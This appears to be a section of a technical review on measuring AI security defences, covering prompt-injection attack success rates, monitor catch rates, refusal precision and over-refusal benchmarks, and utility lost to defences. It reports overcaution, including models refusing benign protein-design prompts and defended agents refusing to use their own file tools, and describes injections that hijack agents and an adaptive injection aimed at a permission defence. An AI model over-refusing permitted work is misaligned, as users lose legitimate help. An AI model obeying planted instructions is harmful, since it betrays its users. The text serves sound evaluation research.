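Similarly, a monitor has several chances to catch a long attack, but its misses may cluster in the same runs. Attacked runs on Claude Code contained 2.4 harmful actions on average. If the auditor had an independent 86% chance of catching each one, it would catch at least one in about 99% of runs with that many. But its first block fell on a harmful action in 87.5% of runs. Earlier false blocks and runs with only one harmful action explain some of the shortfall, and clustered misses may explain the rest.

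### Agents that fail at the attack

A weak agent can look secure because it lacks the skill to finish a long attack. In DTap, GPT-OSS-120B had one of the lower attack success rates (ASRs) for indirect attacks, at 28.5%, but it completed only 36.2% of benign tasks. On customer-records tasks, attacks succeeded 9.3% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B and 66.4% with GPT-5.2. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 4.2% of the benign tasks in that group, so its low ASR is almost no evidence that it resists attacks. Li, He and colleagues saw the same pattern with Magistral Small, the only one of their eight agents with a final ASR below 90%. Its ASR was 77.8%, yet it refused at most 3.1% of the time, and they attribute its lower ASR to a lack of ability.

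An agent may resist an attack only because it isn't capable enough to carry it out. This kind of security disappears when the operator switches to a better model. It also makes equal attack success rates misleading. With no defence on AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had an attack success rate of 11.9%, but Claude completed 60% of benign tasks and Llama completed 10%.

Mistakes can also make more capable agents seem more resistant to attack than they are. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested whether Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build would carry attacks on web software through to the server. Each did so in 38 to 40 of 44 cases. The agents' results differed slightly because of errors in execution, and similar errors disrupted their benign tasks.

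Counting the user's task and the attack together makes the problem visible. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work for different users, reports these outcomes:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | 117 | 640 |
| User's task failed | 1,035 | 1,951 |

Attacks succeeded in 1,152 of 3,743 runs, an ASR of 31%. In the remaining 69%, the agents completed the user's task only a quarter of the time.

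Researchers have tried to correct for agents' incompetence by changing the denominator of the attack success rate (ASR). *MobileWorldSafety* excludes runs in which the agent was too weak to reach the planted text. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't correct for agents that read the text and then fail to carry out the attack. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports the ASR among only the runs in which the agent completed the user's task. Applied to *WeClawArena*, that rule would give an ASR of 15% (117 of 757 runs) and would ignore 90% of the successful attacks. Some of those attacks aim to make the user's task fail, for example by wrecking a negotiation, so the rule could never count them.

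Dividing the ASR by the share of benign tasks completed is no better, because the attacker's goal may be easier than the user's. On DTap's medical tasks, GPT-OSS-120B completed 35.8% of benign tasks but 62.1% of indirect attacks. A more direct check is to have the user request a harmless version of the attacker's goal that needs the same tools and number of steps. If an agent can't email a blank file to the user's second address when asked, its failure to email a secret file to a stranger isn't evidence that it resisted the attack.

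An agent's incompetence can also make a defence look worse. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that checks actions before they run, examined 813 attacked cases in which the agent did not finish the user's task. In 597 of them, the defence had blocked nothing that the task needed.

### How to record a multi-step test

- Success event: the attacker's intended effect exists at the end of the run, according to a check that doesn't depend on the defence's alerts or the agent's final reply. Partial completion and alerts raised after the harm get separate counts.
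- Denominator: all attacked runs, with the number of runs per scenario and of attacker messages per run. Each stage also gets a rate among the runs that reached it, and the record states whether the agent performed the earlier stages or started from an invented history.
- Benign control: the same tasks with no attack, at their full length and with the defence on and off, plus a harmless version of the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request.
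- Utility measure: the share of benign runs in which the agent completes the whole task, next to a four-way count of task and attack outcomes in the attacked runs.
- False positive: the defence blocks or flags a legitimate action. The record gives the rate per action, the share of benign runs with at least one false positive, and the number of actions per run.

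## Refusal precision

A chatbot that refuses an innocent question produces a false positive, as does a monitor that blocks a refund the shop owes. Precision and recall apply to refusals as they do to any other block. *Refusal precision* is the share of a system's refusals that were right, and *refusal recall* is the share of the requests it should refuse that it does refuse. The *false-refusal rate*, also called over-refusal, is the false-positive rate for refusals, which is the share of legitimate requests that the system refuses.

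Most papers report the false-refusal rate, which matters to users with innocent questions. Few report precision, which an operator needs when using a log of refusals to decide whether to investigate the people whose requests were refused.

### The effect of the base rate

Let π be the *base rate*, the share of all requests that the system should refuse. Let r be its recall and f its false-refusal rate. Correct refusals then make up πr of all requests and false refusals make up (1 − π)f, so

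precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose r is 95% and f is 0.5%. If one request in ten is harmful, 10,000 requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 9,000 legitimate ones. The system refuses 950 of the harmful requests and 45 of the legitimate ones, so its precision is 950 / 995, or about 95%. If one request in a thousand is harmful, 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones and 99,900 legitimate ones. The system refuses 95 of the harmful requests and about 500 of the legitimate ones, so its precision is about 16%, although the system is the same.

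The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

correct refusals : false refusals = π / (1 − π) × r / f

Only r / f depends on the system, and here it is 190. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, the odds that a refused request is harmful are 190 to 1, so precision is 99.5%. Harmful requests are usually much rarer in deployment, so precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision there. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for those models, assumes that the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

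When harmful requests are rare, precision depends mostly on the false refusal rate, f. If one request in a thousand is harmful, perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, but halving f would raise it to 28%. Reaching 95% precision would require an f of about 0.005%, or one false refusal in 20,000 legitimate requests. To be confident that f is that low, an evaluator would need to test about 60,000 legitimate requests without a single refusal, by the 3/n rule.

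An operator with access to real traffic can estimate precision without knowing π. If people read 200 randomly chosen refusals and judge 32 of them correct, the estimated precision is 16%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 22%. The sample can't be used to estimate recall, because it excludes harmful requests that the system answered.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

Early tests of over-refusal used safe requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest (2023) has 250 hand-written safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 automatically generated prompts. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that OR-Bench found a positive correlation between safety and over-refusal across 32 models.

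A model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe prompts, so the score means little without the refusal rate on harmful ones. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so one refusal changes the rate by 0.4 percentage points, and a model that refuses none of them could still have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2% on similar prompts. OR-Bench is large enough to avoid this problem, but its 80,000 prompts are hard to check by hand, so some may not be as harmless as intended.

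Both lists deliberately collect requests that models tend to refuse, so the test result is also not the f in the formula. Suppose a model refuses 5% of such requests and no others, and they make up 1% of legitimate traffic. Its false-refusal rate in use is 0.05%, a hundredth of the test result. For specialists, the test result can instead be too low, because their ordinary work may trigger far more refusals than general questions do.

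### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues tested this kind of specialist work in May 2026 with RefusalBench, which has 141 prompts on protein design in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the task stays the same and the target changes. The benign version uses a human protein, and the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen. The *dual-use* version, where the work could serve good or bad ends, uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. If a model answers one version and refuses another, the target is the likely reason.

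The researchers sent each prompt five times to 19 models and had other models classify the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The study measured how well the models chose which requests to refuse using *Youden's J*, which is recall minus the false-refusal rate. J is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that refuses harmful and legitimate requests equally often, including one that refuses everything.

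The table shows eight of the models. The first J treats the dual-use prompts as the requests to refuse. The second uses a separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J, dual-use | Clearly harmful refused | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.23 |
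| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 10.7% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but hardly distinguished between benign and dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the highest J by either definition. Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6 and had a much lower J. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so further refusals could not improve recall. Of the 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 newly refused, 21 were benign.

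Gemini 3.1 Pro scores poorly on the first J and excellently on the second, because it answered most dual-use prompts but refused the clearly harmful ones. GPT-5.4 Mini shows the opposite pattern, though the scoring may explain part of this. A simple program scored replies to the clearly harmful requests by searching for refusal phrases, so it could have missed indirect refusals. These made up about a third of GPT-5.4 Mini's refusals on dual-use prompts.

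One limit of J is that it gives recall and the false-refusal rate equal weight, whatever the base rate. If one request in a thousand is harmful, ranking systems by J amounts to treating an answered harmful request as 999 times as bad as a refused legitimate one. Precision can also mislead when reported without recall. Llama 3.3 70B had 100% precision on dual-use and benign attempts, although it refused only one of the 235 dual-use attempts and none of the benign ones.

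Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts in a smaller test with 36 prompts. The rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies, mostly because one system prompt told the model to refuse when in doubt. The main test is also limited by its size, with only 47 prompts in each group. If a model's five replies to a prompt always agreed, a measured refusal rate of 0% on benign prompts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

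### Answers that partly comply

A yes-or-no count of refusals has no category for replies that help with only part of the request. Weidener and colleagues classed 15.8% of all replies as partial answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 16.2% of dual-use prompts and partly answered another 64.3%. If partial answers count as refusals, its dual-use refusal rate rises from 17% to about 81%.

Counting all partial answers as compliance, or all of them as refusals, misclassifies some replies. A partial answer that gives the full procedure with a warning attached should count as compliance, while one that offers only safe background information should count as a refusal. A warning is also not a reliable sign of caution. Among nine models that often gave partial answers to dual-use prompts, only 32.4% of those answers cited safety or possible misuse as the reason for holding back.

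Counting partial answers as refusals also raises the false-refusal rate. Across all 19 models, it would increase refusals of dual-use prompts from 41.8% to about 55% and refusals of benign prompts from 20.0% to about 38%, narrowing the gap from 22 points to 17. An evaluator should therefore count partial answers separately for harmful and legitimate requests, and have a judge decide whether each one included the harmful part or left out something the user needed.

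### Who decides what a model should refuse

Recall, precision and J all depend on each request being labelled correctly. RefusalBench's dual-use prompts describe legitimate research; for example, a protein that binds to a toxin might be a step towards an antidote. Answering these prompts may be careless or correct. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts could settle whether refusals of the borderline and dual-use prompts were justified.

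The labels given to disputed requests can change refusal precision a great deal. Suppose a system makes 100 refusals, of which 60 are clearly right, 15 are clearly wrong and 25 are disputed. Its precision is 60% if the disputed refusals count as wrong and 85% if they count as right. Reporting both figures is more honest than choosing one label for each disputed request.

Anthropic blocks some dual-use cybersecurity requests to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, including requests to develop exploits, even though defenders write exploits to find weaknesses. Professionals can apply for an exemption. Refusing a security tester who has no exemption is correct under Anthropic's policy, but it still prevents legitimate work.

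The right policy also varies between deployments. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant built on the same model. Both may need to refuse requests for political manipulation while answering factual questions about the same election, but they may draw the line in different places. The paper calls this line "a normative deployment choice, not objective ground truth". An evaluator therefore has to label requests against a written policy, and a precision figure for one deployment may not apply to another.

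### Refusals based on position and wording

A system can also refuse requests that are clearly harmless. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026, measured how strongly defences against prompt injection react to position, trigger words and topic in harmless prompts.

To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with and without StruQ and SecAlign, two kinds of training that teach a model to ignore instructions inside data. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Without StruQ, it failed to answer 4% of second questions. Mistral with SecAlign failed to answer 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. Without SecAlign, it failed to answer 2.3% of second questions.

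The Llama result is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama's second question was in the field that these defences train a model to treat as data, so ignoring it was close to what the training intended. The Mistral result is more convincing because Mistral received both questions in the same block of instructions. The study also counted any reply without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so some of the refusals may be garbled or incomplete answers.

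The researchers tested trigger words with 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks. The table gives the share that each of five filters flagged. The last column uses the same prompts without the trigger words.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
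| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The study emphasises the difference between the first two columns, which is 49 points for LakeraGuard. But those columns use different prompts. Removing the trigger words lowered LakeraGuard's rate by only 11 points, so most of the difference must come from something else in the prompts. The words mattered more for ProtectAI v2, where removing them lowered the rate by 30 points. (A filter's rates also depend on its threshold.)

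The trained models reacted less to trigger words. Llama 3 with SecAlign flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of those with trigger words, while Mistral with SecAlign flagged almost none of either. The test measured whether the models labelled prompts as attacks, so the results may not predict how often they would refuse them.

The evidence for an effect of topic is the weakest. Three sets of exam questions cover subjects far from those in the defences' training data. Average accuracy on them fell from 31.6% to 12.8% for Llama 3 with StruQ and from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But three of the four averages for defended models match those from the two-question test, apart from rounding, so the drop may be due to the position of the questions as much as their topic.

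Tests of over-refusal that use only ordinary harmless prompts can miss false alarms. Llama 3 with StruQ flagged 0.7% of such prompts, compared with 2.2% for the undefended model, but it flagged 12.4% of harmless prompts containing trigger words. An evaluator who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that the defence reduced false alarms.

### Refusal rates in system cards

Developers often find that refusals of harmful and benign requests rise together. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports a test of Claude Code with 61 malicious requests, such as writing malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a security test. Each request ran ten times. In the table, J and precision are calculated by counting every permitted request that the agent failed to complete as a refusal. Precision is calculated on the assumption that one request in ten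 is malicious.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed | J | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 0.74 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% | 0.85 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 0.90 | 67% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 0.90 | 97% |

Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6 but completed fewer permitted ones. Its J is higher, but its precision is lower and would be at any base rate, because r / f fell from about 29 to 11. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 have almost the same J but very different precision. The test is small, though, and Sonnet 5's decline of 5.8 points on permitted requests is between three and four of the 61 prompts.

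The share of harmless responses to harmful requests and the false-refusal rate don't have to rise together. Opus 4.8 did better than Sonnet 5 on both halves of the test. In Anthropic's general test of sensitive requests in seven languages, without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave fewer harmless responses than Sonnet 4.6 (96.65% against 97.71%) and more false refusals (0.59% against 0.40%). Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product raised Sonnet 5's harmless responses to 99.20% and its false refusals to 1.54%. Later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

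These low false-refusal rates come from models without the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. In RefusalBench, which tested Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's public service, the model refused 32.3% of benign prompts, about 80 times the 0.40% in the card. The two tests also used very different prompts, so the safeguards may explain only part of the gap. But on RefusalBench's 15 clearly harmful requests, all the refusals from Claude models came from a content filter. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign requests in Anthropic's test, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos model, is powerful* cites a measurement in which the released version refused or handed over to a weaker model on 8% to 9% of tasks. The false-refusal rate for a model alone can therefore be far below the rate for the product that people use.

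### Training with harmless counterparts

López-Ávila and colleagues showed that training a model on refusals alone can make it refuse many safe requests. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, a problem that the other results did not show.

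One remedy for over-refusal is to add harmless counterparts of the harmful requests to the training data. Each counterpart stays close to the original topic but asks for something legitimate. On these examples, training penalises the model for departing from its original answers, so it learns to refuse the manipulation without refusing the whole topic.

In a separate comparison on 1,539 new pairs of requests, adding the counterparts reduced refusals of the harmless requests from 32.9% to 4.2% and of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. If one request in ten were harmful, precision would rise from 24% to 70%. However, the model would answer about 50% more harmful requests than before. The evidence comes from one topic and mainly one model.

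Combining the two rates into a single score can hide over-refusal. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) trained a small model to explore harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning but still give a safe answer. They report a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.892 for more conventional training. The score is the quadratic mean of the share of attacks resisted (a) and the share of harmless requests answered (b), or √((a² + b²) / 2). A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that got 70% of both kinds of request right. Kim and Kumar also plot the two rates separately, which avoids the problem.

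## Utility preservation

A defence can interfere with useful work even when the model doesn't refuse a legitimate request. A defended agent may run out of time, drop a sentence from a translation, or finish the job at several times the usual cost. A developer might check for such problems by running the defended model on standard benchmarks, but unchanged scores may not rule them out.

That conclusion depends on what the benchmarks measure, because "utility" can mean at least four things:

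- *General ability* is how well the model answers exam questions, solves mathematical problems or writes code.
- *Task completion* is the share of legitimate tasks that the deployed system finishes, with its own tools, prompts and filters.
- *Fidelity* is how far the model keeps instruction-like text as data when the task needs it, instead of dropping it.
- *Cost* is the time, tokens and model calls that the work takes.

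Many standard benchmarks measure only general ability. A model can keep its exam scores and still fail as an agent, because exams usually involve no tools and no documents that contain instructions.

The test must also be large enough to detect a loss. If an agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's 97 tasks fell from 60% to 50%, the usual 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from −4 to 24 percentage points. Finding "no significant fall" on a test of this size is therefore compatible with the agent losing a quarter or more of the tasks it used to complete.

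### Points lost and share lost

*Retained utility* is the defended system's utility divided by the undefended system's utility on the same tasks:

R = U(defended) / U(undefended)

The share of utility lost is 1 − R, and the points lost are U(undefended) − U(defended). If two defences start from the same undefended score, they rank in the same order on both measures. The rankings can differ when the starting scores differ, which is common because researchers test defences on different models and tasks.

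In tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL reduced GPT-4o-mini's utility from 66.7% to 26.3% on AgentDojo, and Progent reduced it from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn. The drop was slightly larger with CaMeL (40.4 percentage points against 40.0), but the agent kept 39% of its original utility with CaMeL and only 14% with Progent.

Percentage points lost are more useful to an operator who wants to know how many more tasks per hundred will fail. The share of utility lost is better for comparing defences across agents of different ability, but it is unreliable when the undefended agent rarely succeeds. If an agent completes 4 tasks out of 100 without a defence and 3 with it, the measured loss is a quarter of its utility, based on a difference of one task.

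### Agents that fail at the first step

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested whether models trained to resist prompt injection with StruQ and SecAlign still work as agents. They say such defences typically reject over 90% of attacks, with a false-positive rate below 5%, in tests with a single prompt and reply.

The agents had up to ten steps for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Li and Zhao included no real attacks but added attack-like phrases to about 30% of tool results. An agent takes its first action before reading any tool result, so those phrases can't have caused a failure at that step.

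| Model and defence | Valid first action | Runs completed | Retained utility | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 96.9% | 86.6% | | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 93% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 74% | 7.8 |
| Mistral 7B, none | 97.9% | 50.5% | | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 29% | 8.7 |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 2% | 9.9 |

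With StruQ, most first actions were malformed, while agents using SecAlign often refused to act. In one case, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder, and the agent replied that it could not access files, although it had a tool for that. The software around the model treats a refusal as an error and tries again, so an agent that keeps refusing uses up all ten steps.

The completion rates are probably too high. In every row, completed runs and runs that hit the step limit add up to 100%, which suggests that a run counted as complete whenever the agent stopped before the limit, even if its result was wrong. This would explain why Llama 3 8B completed 86.6% of the tasks when GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, completed 66.7% in the tests by Ma and colleagues. It may also explain why Llama 3 with StruQ got its first action wrong in 77% of runs but completed 80% of them.

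One result in the paper counts against its claim that the conflict between defence and competence is fundamental. Meta SecAlign, a later version of the defence from Meta, produced a valid first action in 94.8% of runs and completed 85.6%, only one point below the undefended agent. The comparison is imperfect because Meta SecAlign uses Llama 3.1 8B and the undefended agent used Llama 3 8B, but it shows that an agent can work well after this kind of training. The paper's results come only from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

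### Keeping text that looks like an instruction

A model can finish its task and still lose part of the input. Suppose a user asks for a Spanish translation of some product reviews, and one review tells the reader to ignore the others and call the product terrible. The model fails if it obeys that sentence, but also if it leaves the sentence out, since the user wanted all of the text translated. The omission and a faithful translation count the same towards the attack success rate, because the model didn't obey the instruction in either case.

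Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to separate these outcomes. Each test item contains a planted sentence and is designed so that obeying the sentence, processing it as data and ignoring it lead to different outputs. In one example, the task is to list every university in a passage that mentions two. The planted sentence is "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys it answers "California". A model that processes it as data lists three universities, and a model that ignores it lists two. If the planted sentence had instead told the model to reply with the word "injected", processing and ignoring it would both have produced the same list of two.

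SecFid has 1,168 items: 310 on extracting names, 307 on counting them, 278 on translation and 273 on editing. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings. *Security* is the share of items on which the model does not execute the planted sentence, and *fidelity* is the share on which the model does not ignore that sentence.

No configuration did very well on both security and fidelity. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. Two Llama models with SecAlign were the most secure, at 99.3%, with fidelity of 71.0% and 73.9%. Most closed models had security between these extremes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 85.2% security and 67.7% fidelity, for example, and GPT-5.4 had 74.0% and 83.2%.

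Two defences can also reach similar security in different ways. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign and with DefensiveTokens, which puts a few special tokens in front of the prompt. The rates in a row may not add up to 100%, because a model can both translate a question and answer it, or produce something that fits none of the categories.

| Defence | Executed | Ignored | Processed as data |
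|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

The undefended model executed the planted sentence in 574 items. SecAlign *repaired* 54.0% of these (the model now processed the sentence as data) and *suppressed* 36.6% (the model now ignored it). DefensiveTokens repaired 26.8% and suppressed 60.3%.

The definition of fidelity exaggerates the trade-off. A reply that says only "California" counts towards fidelity because the model did not ignore the planted sentence, even though the attack succeeded. The undefended Llama 3.1 8B therefore scored 92.3% on fidelity while processing only half of the planted sentences as data. SecAlign lowered fidelity to 73.9% but raised the share processed as data by 17 points. On the second measure, SecAlign is better for a user who needs the whole text translated.

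The fairest test of how much a defence reduces utility uses the 594 items on which the undefended model was not hijacked. The published rates imply that SecAlign ignored the planted sentence in about 95 of these (16%) and DefensiveTokens in about 280 (47%), while the undefended model ignored it in at most 90. SecAlign's extra omissions are therefore mostly on items where the undefended model was hijacked, whereas DefensiveTokens also worsened responses on many items that the undefended model had handled safely.

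Across seven closed models, the highest reasoning setting they shared raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9, but the extra reasoning takes time and tokens.

Hermon and colleagues also showed that further training can ease the trade-off. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model with SecAlign to prefer processing a planted sentence to ignoring it, and ignoring it to executing it. The training used extraction, counting and translation items but no editing items. On all 273 editing items, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security rose from 98.9% to 99.3%. The undefended model scored 83.9% for fidelity and 44.7% for security on the same items, according to the project's web page, *SecFid* (2026). The retrained model therefore kept almost as much of the text as the undefended one while resisting nearly every planted sentence. However, Hermon and colleagues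 tested this training on only one small model, and the editing items used the same kind of planted question as the training items. They did not test attacks that adapt to the defence.

In a smaller test with 252 tool-using scenarios, however, GPT-5.4 had 100% security and 67.1% fidelity, while undefended Llama 3.3 70B had 72.2% security and 44.0% fidelity. The stronger model did better on both measures, so low fidelity is not simply a result of higher security.

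### Time, tokens and model calls

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. The agent may have to choose a tool, fill in a detail such as an account number, follow an if-then rule, do a calculation, or carry out instructions in a document the user has told it to follow. By their classification, 34 of 41 published defences cannot support such tasks, because they allow only actions that follow from the user's request.

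On GPT-4o-mini, Progent and MELON almost eliminated attacks that switch the agent to another tool, but did little against attacks that change a detail, a condition or a calculation. Defences that only change the prompt, such as delimiters around untrusted text, kept utility near the undefended level but gave little protection. The table shows usage for some of the defences as a percentage of the undefended agent's usage. Tool Filter limits the agent's choice of tools, and Task Shield uses another model to check that each action serves the user's task.

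| Defence | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt sandwiching | 105% | 107% | 102% |
| Tool Filter | 84% | 77% | 92% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% | 111% |
| MELON | 192% | 213% | 155% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% | 274% |

Wang and colleagues attribute Progent's apparent time savings to early refusals, which end a run before the agent has completed the task. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the average time per run by the share of tasks completed. Suppose an agent completes 60% of tasks without a defence and 30% with one that cuts the time per run by 21%. The time per completed task is then about 1.6 times what it was without the defence.

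Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in three of AgentDojo's environments. They paired the first eight user tasks in each environment with every attacker goal and ran the whole test three times. The completion rates below come from runs with AgentDojo's standard attack.

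| Environment | ASR, no defence | ASR, Progent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0 | 0% |
| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 26.7 | 56% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.8 | 49% |

Utility fell by more percentage points in office work than in chat, but by a larger proportion in chat. In banking, Progent stopped nine-tenths of the otherwise successful attacks with no measured loss of utility. In office work, the undefended agent never carried out an injected instruction, so Progent prevented no attacks, yet it halved the number of completed tasks. On average, ASR fell from 25.8% to 4.2% and the completion rate fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, but these averages don't show the difference between environments.

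Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection designed to make Progent permit the attacker's action. Attacks still succeeded just 2.6% of the time, but the team tried only one such template.

With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model writes a set of permissions for each task and revises them as the agent works. The agent also completed fewer tasks, so each completed task took about 25 times as many calls. Wang and colleagues measured almost no increase in tokens with Progent, so the overhead probably depends heavily on how the operator configures it.

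The loss of utility may also depend on the configuration. Narisetty and colleagues had the small Qwen model write the permissions, whereas Progent's developers used GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues found a loss of only 3.5 points with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Narisetty and colleagues also published no completion rates for runs without an attack, which would more directly show the loss of utility for ordinary users.

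### When a weaker model answers

Utility is harder to define when a defence sends a request to another model instead of blocking it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved partners and Claude Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 has added classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and developing frontier AI. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. Developers using the API get a refusal by default but can turn on the same fallback.

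Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, comparing them measures the effect of the safeguards. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on the command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In the Terminal-Bench run, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials fell back to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 retained 96% of Mythos 5's score on Terminal-Bench. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, scored 82.7% on its own. Mythos 5, the unrestricted model, scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 kept only 1.6 points of that advantage, or about 30%. Neither gap is precise, because the benchmark has only 89 different tasks. When the fallback is nearly as good as the main model, retained utility stays high even if the defence removes most of what users pay extra for.

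Published results can omit some of the utility lost to safeguards. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5 on ProgramBench, in which a model reconstructs a program from its compiled form, because the classifiers block that kind of task. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%. An average over only the benchmarks with scores for both models therefore excludes the one where the safeguards interfere most.

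Testers who had access only to Fable 5 couldn't measure retained utility directly. They also had to decide how to score a task that Fable 5 declined. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted Opus 4.8's fallback answers as part of Fable 5's score. It recorded a fallback in about 8% of tasks in its index, mostly science questions, while Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of user sessions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because refusals were frequent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Vals AI's results with each refusal counted as a failure.

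In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported the successor's scores under both rules, along with the number of fallbacks. From these, readers can calculate a third score that excludes every task on which a fallback model helped. The two published scores differed most on SRE Bench.

| Model and test | Fallback answers count | Refusals count as failures | Refused tasks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
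| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | not published |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% | not published |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

The overall index hardly changes, but the science score falls by more than 37 points. A biologist whose software has no fallback would therefore lose much more utility to the safeguards than someone whose work resembles the average of the index, who would notice little difference.

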